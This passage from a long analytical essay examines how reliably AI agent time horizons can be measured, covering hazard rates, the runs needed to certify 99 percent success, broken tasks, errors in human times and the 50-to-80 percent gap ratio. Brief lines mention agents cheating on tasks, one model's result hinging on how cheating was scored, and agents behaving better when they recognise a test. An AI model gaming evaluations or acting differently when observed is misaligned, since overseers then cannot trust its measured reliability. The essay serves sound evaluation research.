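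The evidence for a rising hazard is fairly strong in TH1.0 but depends on the source of the human times in TH1.1. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also changed. Across all the TH1.1 models that Zhao could analyse, the median factor was 1.58 with all tasks, 1.72 with measured times and 1.97 with estimated times, which is almost exactly what a constant hazard would give. Errors in the human times or differences between the two groups of tasks might explain this, but Zhao could not establish which. The two suites share 155 tasks, so TH1.1 is not an independent test of the TH1.0 result.

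In Zhao's main analyses, no model's interval was entirely above two, so the repeated runs give no evidence that hazards fall. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two kinds of evidence point in opposite directions. Its flat curve, with a slope of about 0.6, suggests a steeply falling hazard, but its repeated runs give a factor of 1.45, which suggests a rising one. The interval from different batches just includes two, however.

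These results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with METR's data. One is that runs of the same task are independent. Faults shared between runs would make the hazard seem to rise when it does not. These faults would need to produce a correlation of at least 0.57 to bring any of the TH1.0 frontier estimates back to a constant hazard, and Zhao's test for them was too imprecise to exclude this. Comparing runs from different batches removes only the faults confined to one batch. The results also assume that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, and that any tendency for METR to rerun harder or easier tasks was the same at every length.

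An even larger assumption is that a one-hour task resembles the first hour of a two-hour task. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so its data cannot show whether this is true. If the assumption is wrong, Zhao's result may mean only that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. For example, a bug that takes two hours to fix might require an insight that one-hour bugs never do, even if the agent doesn't become less reliable as it works.

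### Changing the length of one task

Comparing different tasks of different lengths does not solve this problem. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in four length groups. Average success was 76 percent on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 60 percent at 5 to 30 minutes, 51 percent at 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52 percent on longer tasks. They concluded that errors compound faster than they would under a constant hazard rate. For one model, Qwen3 30B, success fell from 76 percent on the shortest tasks to 22 percent on tasks of 30 minutes to 2 hours, compared with the 33 percent expected under a constant hazard rate.

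That prediction assumes that tasks in the third group take four times as long as those in the first, but they take people at least six times as long. With a factor of six, a constant hazard predicts 19 percent, slightly below the observed rate. The decline also depended heavily on the kind of work. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average score for completed parts of a task fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, where an hour of human work might take an agent only four to eight tool calls.

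Other researchers have varied only the number of steps in a task, keeping the type of step the same. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* calculates that falling below 50 percent would take 69 steps if accuracy stayed at 99 percent per step.

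To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. Even when the history contained no mistakes, models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, though the largest models hardly declined. The hazard is the risk of failure in runs that have not yet failed, so only this decline bears directly on it. Mistakes in the history lowered accuracy further, and larger models were just as vulnerable to them. Mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering.

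Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in one turn. At an accuracy of at least 80 percent, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning completed at most six. The task provides both the plan and the necessary facts, so these step counts cannot be converted into horizons for ordinary work.

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models without tools repeat a simple operation, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next one. A constant error rate did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Success rates stayed high on short problems and then collapsed, falling to one half at between 7 and 344 steps, depending on the model and task. A Weibull curve with a rising hazard fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases, but the data did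 not clearly distinguish it from three other curves that also collapse.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied strings of quantum operators, its success rate fell to one half at about 80 steps with the work in one piece, 136 with it split in two and 155 with it split in three. Under a constant hazard, splitting the work would not have helped. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it often made mistakes when putting correct pieces back together. Hou and colleagues analysed only whole answers, so their results don't show whether the later steps were riskier or every step was riskier in a longer problem.

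Mittal (2026) found in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that a constant hazard fit best of three simple curves in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last. These averages include steps after the first mistake, so the drop may reflect failure to recover rather than a rising hazard. On a task that involves following a chain of clues, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87 percent of runs with 8 steps and 13 percent with 16, where a constant hazard would predict 76 percent. Some of Mittal's results are erratic. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded more often with four steps than with two.

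*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) provides the most direct measurement. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row, and Serval scored three parts of the work at every step. The risk of a first mistake in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. The risk stayed roughly steady for copying a code and adding two numbers, and the model never lost count of the records in 8,000 steps.

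Recognizing repeated records became harder later in the task, so even the rise in recognition errors does not mean that the model became worse at the same job. Some late records repeated ones from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could not happen near the start, and the model had more old records to confuse with new ones. When a record repeated one from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often in the second half than in the first. A single task can therefore have parts with different hazards, and a part can become riskier because the work becomes harder.

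None of these experiments found a falling hazard, but they gave models little chance to find and fix mistakes, which agents can do on METR's tasks. An agent can also make a fatal mistake long before anyone could notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 1,794 runs by coding agents in which failures typically began early and became visible late. In the same runs, the hazard could appear to fall if measured by when failures begin, and to rise if measured by when they become visible.

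### An experiment that could decide

Zhao proposes testing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs at each. For example, an evaluator could take a 12-hour software project and turn its first hour, first three hours and first six hours into separate tasks, each with its own test and a measured human time. If an agent completes the whole project half the time, the three kinds of hazard predict clearly different success rates on the shorter versions:

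| Part of the project | Falling hazard (shape 0.6) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard (shape 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 86 percent | 94 percent | 99.5 percent |
| First 3 hours | 74 percent | 84 percent | 96 percent |
| First 6 hours | 63 percent | 71 percent | 84 percent |

The evaluator could also start some runs from a correct version of the first six hours and others from a version with a planted mistake. Comparing them would show how often the agent repairs the mistake and whether it makes more, which the evaluator could not distinguish from success rates alone. One project would not be enough, because its hardest step might happen to fall in the eleventh hour. The evaluator would need many projects of each length to average out such accidents and to measure how much difficulty varies between projects, because a 99 percent horizon for unfamiliar work depends on that variation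 as well as on the hazard.

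## Working out how many tasks and runs a high threshold needs

An evaluator can avoid relying on the shape of a curve by giving an agent many tasks of one length and counting its failures. If the agent succeeds more than 99 percent of the time, and success rates fall as tasks get longer, its 99 percent horizon is at least that length. This method is difficult because it takes many tasks and runs.

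### Runs without a failure

Suppose an agent's runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is *p*ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is above *p*, the evaluator needs a series of successes so long that an agent with a rate of exactly *p* would complete it at most 5 percent of the time:

*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which is the same as *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(*p*).

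For 99 percent, the formula gives −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the evaluator needs 299 runs. A good approximation is three divided by the failure rate. A single failure makes the test much longer:

| Success rate to exceed | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 14 | 22 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

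The evaluator has to choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473 gives an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 percent to 7.6 percent. Testing many versions of an agent causes a similar problem. If a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true success rate of 99 percent, the chance that at least one completes 299 runs without a failure is 64 percent.

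Good agents often fail this test too. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. To give it an 80 percent chance of passing, while still limiting a 99 percent agent's chance to 5 percent, the evaluator would need roughly 1,900 runs and have to allow up to 12 failures.

### Why repeated runs count for less

These figures assume that every run provides new information, but an agent's runs on the same task tend to agree. If each task gets *m* runs and the correlation between them is ρ, the usual correction multiplies the required number of runs by

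1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With six runs per task and a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is 4.5, so the 299 runs become about 1,350, on 225 tasks of the same length. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging from one second to 30 hours.

The 0.7 is an illustrative value, close to the correlation of 0.67 in the earlier simplified GPT-5 example. That example describes tasks near GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, and the correlation could be quite different on tasks the agent rarely fails. The next table shows how much the correlation matters.

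| Correlation between runs | Tasks needed to show 99 percent | Runs, at six per task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 75 | 450 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 225 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 299 | 1,794 |

The correction is designed for the precision of an average, so it is only approximate for a test that allows no failures. If success rates vary between tasks according to the beta distribution in Nguyen and Fithian's model, a correlation of 0.7 would require about 170 tasks and just over 1,000 runs. By either calculation, running a new task provides more evidence than repeating an old one. An evaluator who ran 299 unrelated tasks once each would need no correction.

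Tasks in the same family can also resemble one another, and METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. METR allows for this in its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its results, first choosing families, then tasks within them, then runs. Passing all 228 tasks once would show that an agent's success rate is above 98.7 percent if the tasks were unrelated, but only above 96.3 percent if each family counted as one independent test.

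Thomas Kwa gives a similar number in METR's note on limitations, estimating that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. Without that diversity, he warns, the test could miss the type of task that the agent would fail in actual use. Testing an agent on 300 variations of one database repair could show that it is very reliable at repairing databases, but would show little about its other work.

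### The limit set by broken tasks

A larger suite does not help if too many of its tasks are broken. If 2 percent of the tasks are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent has a 99 percent horizon of zero. Kwa's note therefore requires the share of faulty tasks to be far below 1 percent.

Even a smaller share of broken tasks uses up part of the allowance for failures. If a share *b* of the tasks is impossible to complete, an agent needs a success rate of 0.99/(1 − *b*) on the others to reach 99 percent overall. That is about 99.5 percent if 0.5 percent of tasks are broken, and 99.9 percent if 0.9 percent are broken. In the second case, the agent may fail only one working task in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. A test that allows no failures is even more sensitive to broken tasks. If one task in a thousand is broken, a random set of 299 has a 26 percent chance of containing at least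 one, and a perfect agent would then fail the test.

METR's experience suggests that this standard is hard to meet. When it prepared TH1.1, it removed or changed 55 of the original 170 tasks for reasons other than their human times. Many of those 55 were probably possible to pass, since METR's reasons also included confusing descriptions and tasks that were easy to cheat on. But just four impossible tasks among the 170 would exceed 2 percent.

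When an agent fails a task, the evaluator can check whether anyone has passed it honestly, since one success by a person or another agent proves that it is possible. This is better than discarding every task the agent fails, which would remove genuine failures along with the faulty tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human measurement for 29 percent of its tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded. Those tasks need closer inspection before a failure on them counts against a 99 percent threshold.

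Faulty scoring can also hide failures. If a scoring program accepts half of an agent's wrong solutions, a true success rate of 98 percent will appear to be 99 percent. Reviewers who look only at failed runs will miss this, so they also need to check a random sample of the passes.

### Errors in the human times

Measuring a horizon also requires an estimate of how long each task takes a person, and averaging several people's times makes that estimate more accurate. In Barry's error model, the average of four successful attempts is within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80 percent of the time, compared with a factor of about three for a single attempt. METR typically has about four attempts per task, but not all of them succeed, and expert estimates do not benefit from this averaging.

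Some of the errors are easy to see. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task with an easy and a hard version. METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

Errors like these push the 50 and 80 percent horizons in opposite directions for the strongest agents. The tasks with the longest listed times are likely to include some whose times are too long by chance. An agent that passes them gets credit for harder work than it did, which raises its 50 percent horizon. Other long tasks have listed times that are too short. An agent that fails them seems to have failed at easy work, which lowers its 80 percent horizon.

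Barry used two methods to estimate the size of these effects. First, he capped every task at eight hours, which shortened recent agents' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. Second, he added more random error to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extended that trend backwards to estimate what they would be with no error. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's note gives these results:

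| Curve | 50 percent horizon, before and after | 80 percent horizon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope | 12 hours, 7 hours 38 minutes | 70 minutes, 76 minutes |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours, 7 hours 51 minutes | 96 minutes, 90 minutes |

The correction makes the two curves agree much better. Its effect is even larger at 99 percent, where extending the separate-slope curve gives 71 seconds instead of 19, while the shared-slope estimate stays at about two minutes. Errors in the human times may therefore explain part of the earlier disagreement. But Barry cautions against relying on the exact figures. When he added about as much error as he thinks the data already contain, the 50 percent horizon rose by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent.

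In the LessWrong reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation instead of correcting the horizons. This made the confidence intervals only 14 percent wider, since random errors in different tasks partly cancel out. Adding tasks does not reduce systematic errors, however, so if METR's contractors are consistently slow, increasing the number of tasks from 300 to 3,000 will not correct the horizon.

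Errors in task times matter more at a high threshold. Suppose an agent never fails a task that takes an hour, but 2 percent of the tasks listed at one hour actually take a day, and the agent fails all of those. It scores 98 percent on the tasks listed at one hour, so its 99 percent horizon appears to be below one hour. The same errors would hardly affect its 50 percent horizon.

### How few tasks there are at the decisive lengths

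The number of tasks near the horizon matters more than the total size of the suite. *How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, points out that the best agents' 50 percent horizons stayed between one and four hours that year, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's original suite. Six of these were two to four hours long, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60 percent of the one- to two-hour tasks but failed all of the two- to four-hour ones. Its estimated 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes.

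Fourteen unrelated tasks are just enough to show a success rate above 80 percent, if the agent passes every one. A perfect record on six shows only that the rate is above 61 percent. TH1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and a perfect record on 31 would show a rate above 91 percent.

METR can still estimate a horizon from so few nearby tasks because it also fits its curve to results from much shorter and longer ones. One commenter on the essay re-estimated the 50 percent horizons mainly from nearby tasks and found a similar trend, with somewhat wider confidence intervals. So the essay's criticism applies more to the horizons of individual agents than to the trend. Distant tasks help much less in estimating a 99 percent horizon, because small changes to the curve's shape change that horizon a lot.

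The extrapolated 99 percent horizons of today's agents are mostly between a few seconds and a few minutes. At the bottom of that range, TH1.1 relies on its 66 single-step tasks. Even a perfect record on all 66 would show only that an agent's success rate is above 95.6 percent. METR's note on limitations describes these tasks as lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software. They were good enough for estimating the long-run trend, their original purpose, because it hardly changes if GPT-2's horizon is half a second instead of three, but they would not be good enough for measuring how often a strong agent fails at simple work.

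Longer tasks require much more human work. To test for 99 percent success at eight hours, an evaluator would need 299 unrelated tasks. If four people attempted each task and each attempt took eight hours, the total would be 9,568 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. That excludes the time needed to design the tasks, and some of the attempts would fail.

Adding tasks also does not guarantee that a success rate applies to other work. Descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* argues that developers could train on the same kinds of problem, perhaps without meaning to affect the horizon. An agent trained heavily on cybersecurity contests might pass hundreds of them and still be unreliable at jobs that few developers train for.

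### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Direct testing soon becomes impractical for serious violations. To show that an agent commits a violation in fewer than one run in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 independent runs with no violations. At that rate, an agent that handles a million jobs a year could still commit nearly ten violations.

Anthropic's 2025 work on forecasting rare model behaviours offers a possible way around this. The method estimates how likely each of many test prompts is to produce a particular bad behaviour. This can work even when the behaviour never appears in a sample, because researchers can calculate the probability a language model assigns to a specific output. They then look at how the highest probabilities rise as they test more prompts, and extrapolate to the much larger number of prompts the model will receive in use. Anthropic reported successful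 forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as it had tested.

In a hypothetical example, the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behaviour. For the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts the chance is 1 in 100,000, and for the most dangerous of 10,000 it is 1 in 10,000. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of a million prompts will produce the behaviour 1 time in 100. An evaluator who ran each of the 10,000 prompts once would almost certainly never see the behaviour.

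The forecast assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will receive in use. If users later give the model access to a payment system and none of the tests included one, its worst behaviour may involve payments, which the tests did not cover. The method also assumes that the most dangerous prompts continue the pattern of the less dangerous ones. Researchers can partly check this by making a forecast from the first 1,000 prompts and comparing it with the results from the next 100,000, but a pattern that holds up to 100,000 prompts may still fail at ten million.

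The calculation is harder for agents. An agent can delete the wrong files at any of hundreds of steps and with many different commands, so there may be no single output whose probability researchers could calculate. They would have to estimate the chance of a violation from repeated runs, which are expensive, or from shorter pieces of a run, which may leave out the circumstances that lead to a violation. If the agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the forecast will be too optimistic however many prompts they use.

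Even so, the method is better suited to violations than to ordinary failures. A developer needs to know whether a catastrophic action is likely to happen even once in a year of use, which depends largely on the most dangerous prompts. A success horizon, by contrast, depends on the average over all tasks of a given length, including the many that the agent fails for ordinary reasons.

### What to report with a high-threshold horizon

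Readers can judge a horizon at 95 or 99 percent only if the evaluator also publishes the following:

- The scoring rule, including how it treats cheating and interrupted runs, and whether the evaluator settled it before seeing any results.
- The planned number of runs, any later extension, and how many versions of the agent the evaluator tested.
- The number of tasks, task families and runs near the reported horizon, as well as the totals for the suite.
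- The number of failures near that length, and the success rate that the results demonstrate with 95 percent confidence.
- How often repeated runs of the same task agree, and what correction the evaluator made for this.
- How many tasks a person or another agent has passed honestly, and an estimate of the share that remains broken.
- How many human times come from measured attempts, and how the horizon changes without the estimated ones.
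- Whether the horizon comes from direct tests at that length or from extending a curve, and what a different reasonable curve gives.
- The failure rate on trivial tasks.
- The number of violations in all runs, including failed ones, and how reviewers looked for them.

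## Tracing how the gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons has moved

METR publishes horizons at both 50 and 80 percent, and the ratio between them can be used to check whether reliability is keeping up with capability. The ratio stays the same if both horizons grow at the same rate, and it rises if the length of task that agents complete half the time grows faster than the length they complete 80 percent of the time. The published ratio for leading agents rose from about 4 in early 2025 to more than 10 a year later, but much of that rise may be noise.

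### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest results on 20 November 2026, focusing on the capabilities of public models that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task the best models can complete now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

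Faisal does not give the success rate for the working-week horizon. METR's headline figures are usually 50 percent horizons. If this one is too, and a working week is 40 hours, a gap ratio of 5 would mean an 80 percent horizon of eight hours, or a full day's work, and a ratio of 10 would mean one of four hours, or half a day's work.

Some of the new tasks require judgement, and no program can check the results. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new AI evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and had rated every model a year earlier "clearly below the bar". The suite has only a few such tasks, and Faisal notes that this makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. Having so few tasks also makes it impractical to measure an 80 percent horizon for this kind of work,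 since even a model that never failed would need 14 independent runs to show a success rate above 80 percent.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Random errors in these estimates flatten the fitted curve, so the same agent could have a larger gap ratio on the new suite than on TH1.1 without being less reliable.

### The ratio from one agent to the next

A gap ratio makes sense only if both horizons come from the same suite and the same version of METR's analysis. For example, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon is 138 minutes on TH1.0 and 214 minutes on TH1.1, and its 80 percent horizon on TH1.0 is 25 minutes. The ratio within TH1.0 is 5.5. Using the TH1.1 figure for the 50 percent horizon raises it to 8.6, an increase that comes entirely from mixing the suites but could be mistaken for a large loss of reliability.

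The table keeps the suites apart and also separates TH1.1 results from before and after METR's correction of March 2026.

| Suite | Agent and release date | 50 percent horizon (95 percent interval) | 80 percent horizon | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 15 minutes | 3.7 |
| TH1.0 | o3, April 2025 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 20 minutes | 4.7 |
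| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 86 minutes (44 to 144) | 20 minutes | 4.3 |
| TH1.0 | Grok 4, July 2025 | 109 minutes (48 to 235) | 20 minutes or less | More than 5 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | 173 minutes (81 to 411) | 33 minutes | 5.2 |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
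| TH1.1, uncorrected | Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes (170 to 729) | 42 minutes | 7.6 |
| TH1.1, uncorrected | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 63 minutes | 13.8 |
| TH1.1, corrected | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| TH1.1, corrected | Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours | At least 4 |

The 50 percent horizons for TH1.0 come from the comparison that METR published with TH1.1, so some differ by a few minutes from the figures it first announced. Several of the 80 percent horizons come from less direct evidence. tdo reports that the longest before GPT-5 was 20 minutes, shared by o3 and Claude Opus 4. Grok 4's therefore cannot have been longer, although it had the longest 50 percent horizon at the time. The figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is calculated from the slope in the LessWrong comparison of agents with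 people. Kwa gave the 42-minute figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in his exchange with Moss. If that figure already included the March correction, the model's ratio on TH1.1 would be slightly lower than 7.6.

On TH1.0, the ratios stay between about 4 and 5.5 for most of 2025, close to the average of about 5 in METR's original study. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is then nearly twice the highest of these, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released the same month, has a ratio of 5.2. On TH1.1, the ratio for Opus 4.5 falls to 7.6, so changing the tasks removes roughly half of its apparent difference from the earlier agents.

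The last row gives only a lower limit on the ratio, because METR cannot say how much longer than 16 hours the 50 percent horizon of Mythos Preview is. Naam read the 80 percent horizon of four hours off METR's logarithmic chart. If it were three hours, the ratio would be at least 5.3. If the 50 percent horizon were 40 hours, the ratio would be 10 or more. The results for Mythos Preview are therefore compatible with either a return to the old ratio or a further rise.

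METR also tests only some models and warns against treating its list as complete. When it added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol the next month, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, so Sol has no usable ratio (METR, 2026).

### How much of the rise could be noise

In METR's model the gap ratio is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on β, the slope of the fitted curve. Lowering the slope from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the ratio from 4 to 4.7, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the ratio from 10 to 16. Small errors in estimating a flat slope therefore produce large errors in the ratio.

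Suppose every agent has a true slope of 0.75, which gives a ratio of 6.3, and METR's estimates are off by up to 0.2 in either direction. The ratios would then range from 4.3 to 12.4, which covers most of the table. Many would be around 5 and a few would be very high, much like the published ratios. Plotting the slope or the logarithm of the ratio would be a better way to track the gap over time, because a few high values would not dominate the chart.

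METR has analysed the results for Claude Opus 4.6 in several ways, which gives a more concrete idea of the uncertainty. The table shows the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons in each analysis.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap ratio |
|---|---|
| METR's first published result | 13.8 |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 10.3 |
| With a 99.5 percent ceiling on success | 8.6 |
| With an adjustment for errors in the human times | 6.0 |
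| With one slope for all agents | 5.3 |

The ratio falls by more than half even though the agent's behavior is the same. As an experiment, Barry counted every run on a task under 15 minutes as a success, which lowered the ratio further, to below 4.5. A rise in the ratio from 5 to 10 between two agents is therefore no larger than the difference between two defensible analyses of one agent.

As agents improve, the ratio becomes harder to measure. METR needs tasks on both sides of an agent's horizon to fit the curve well, and the best agents now complete many of the hardest tasks in TH1.1. Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, which had come out two months earlier. Lee quotes David Rein of METR on this result: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration is real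 or a statistical artefact. The same uncertainty applies to the wider gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

The software that runs the tests also adds some variation. METR moved from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the same TH1.0 tasks, METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 minutes with Inspect, while Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. METR did not find a systematic difference between the frameworks on individual tasks. Still, if Sonnet 4.5's 80 percent horizon stayed the same, the higher 50 percent estimate would raise its gap ratio by about a third.

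Choosing agents by their 50 percent horizons probably makes the rise in the gap look larger than it is. A fitted curve that is too flat tends to overestimate a strong agent's 50 percent horizon, so of two equally capable agents, the one with the flatter curve is more likely to set a record. A list of successive record holders will therefore include too many agents whose ratio of 50 to 80 percent horizons is high by chance.

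Barry found that one shared slope predicts new results better than separate slopes, which also suggests that the rise is mostly noise. With a shared slope, the 80 percent trend is the 50 percent trend shifted down by a fixed factor, so it adds no information.

A real rise would also be hard to interpret, because an agent's ratio can rise either when the agent starts failing at simple tasks or when it starts succeeding at tasks that used to be far beyond it. In the LessWrong comparison, METR's human participants had a flatter curve than any of the agents, which gives them an 80 percent horizon of about 8 minutes and a gap ratio of 12.5. Even allowing for the weaknesses of the human data, a ratio of 10 does not prove that an agent is unreliable in a way peculiar to AI.

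An evaluator could separate these two explanations by comparing the raw success rates of successive agents on tasks of, say, 10 to 60 minutes and on tasks of more than eight hours, using the same tasks and scoring rule for every agent. If success on the long tasks rose while success on the shorter ones did not change, the gap would be widening because agents were getting better at long tasks. If success on the shorter tasks fell, the agents would be getting less reliable.

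### Converting the ratio into a delay

A gap ratio is easier to use as a delay, the time between the best agents reaching a given task length at 50 percent and reaching it at 80 percent. If the 80 percent horizon is shorter by a factor of *r*, it has to double log₂(*r*) times to catch up with today's 50 percent horizon. With a doubling time of *D*, this takes

delay = *D* × log₂(*r*).

A ratio of 4 means two doublings, and a ratio of 5 means 2.3. The next table applies the formula to several published doubling times.

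| Doubling time | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | 13 months | 15 months | 21 months |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 9 months | 10 months | 14 months |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 7 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 6 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Noise in the ratio matters less when the gap is expressed in months. Doubling the ratio adds only one doubling time to the delay, so ratios of 5 and 10 give delays that differ by three to six months. The choice of doubling time matters more, since a ratio of 5 gives a delay of 15 months at the rate since 2019 and under 7 months at the rate since 2024.

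Comparing horizons across agents also gives an estimate of the delay, and it avoids dividing two noisy horizons for the same agent. On TH1.1, before the correction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80 percent horizon of 63 minutes. So the best agents took about 12 months to go from completing hour-long tasks 50 percent of the time to completing them 80 percent of the time. Both horizons are uncertain, and the interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes.

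If the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 50 percent horizon, the formula suggests that an agent with an 80 percent horizon of a working week will follow Astra by about 8 months if the ratio is 5, or 12 months if it is 10. This assumes steady growth. According to Naam, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. If horizons sped up by the same factor, the delay would shrink by nearly half. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, so it may not last.

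The formula also holds only if the ratio stays the same. If the 50 percent horizon doubled every 4.3 months but the ratio doubled each year, the 80 percent horizon would double only every 6.7 months, and the delay would keep growing. A widening gap would affect anyone planning to delegate work, so it is worth measuring properly even if the published ratios cannot yet establish it.

### Did a flat stretch of difficulty hold back the 80 percent horizon?

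The best 80 percent horizons on TH1.0 hardly changed during 2025. They were 20 minutes in spring, 25 in August, and 27 and 33 in November. The Decoder said that the 80 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was about the same as that of older models, although its 50 percent horizon was the longest METR had recorded.

A possible reason is the flat stretch in task difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. If difficulty rises more steeply for longer tasks, a horizon could rise quickly through this range and then slow down near 30 minutes.

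Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of two-minute tasks and 76 percent of 30-minute tasks, so its 80 percent horizon is two minutes. A small improvement raises these rates to 83 and 80 percent, which extends the horizon to 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes the curve has a normal slope of 0.8, so a second improvement of the same size extends the horizon only to 40 minutes. The horizon grows fifteenfold the first time and by a third the second time, although the agent improved equally both times.

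The horizons in late 2025 do not fit this account well. Values of 20, 25 and 27 minutes are still inside the flat stretch, where small improvements should have moved the horizon quickly. The 30-minute boundary is approximate and could be nearer 20, but even then the flat stretch would explain only why growth returned to its normal rate after a burst. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, a horizon of 20 minutes in April should have reached 40 by November, and the published values were lower.

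The 50 percent horizon crossed the same range earlier, so it provides a second test. In METR's comparison, GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a 50 percent horizon of 5 or 6 minutes on the new suite. Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, from December 2024. One would expect a rise like this, about sevenfold in seven months, from a flat stretch. However, o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, which could explain the jump by itself. The 50 percent horizon then showed no sign of stalling, reaching about 3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

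METR's method of calculating horizons is another reason for doubt. Its logistic curve has a single slope, so it cannot be flat between 2 and 30 minutes and steeper afterwards. An 80 percent horizon read from that curve depends on results on tasks of all lengths and need not stop where difficulty begins to rise. Nguyen and Fithian's splines can follow the flat stretch, but they improved on the logistic curve mostly for agents much weaker than those of late 2025.

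The standstill is not well established. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5's 80 percent horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes, so a doubling could easily go undetected. The change from TH1.0 to TH1.1 raised Opus 4.5's estimate from 27 to 42 minutes, roughly in line with the old trend. Measurement noise and Opus 4.5's unusually flat curve are enough to explain the standstill. The flat stretch may have contributed, but it better explains how quickly weaker agents advanced from two minutes to thirty.

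### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

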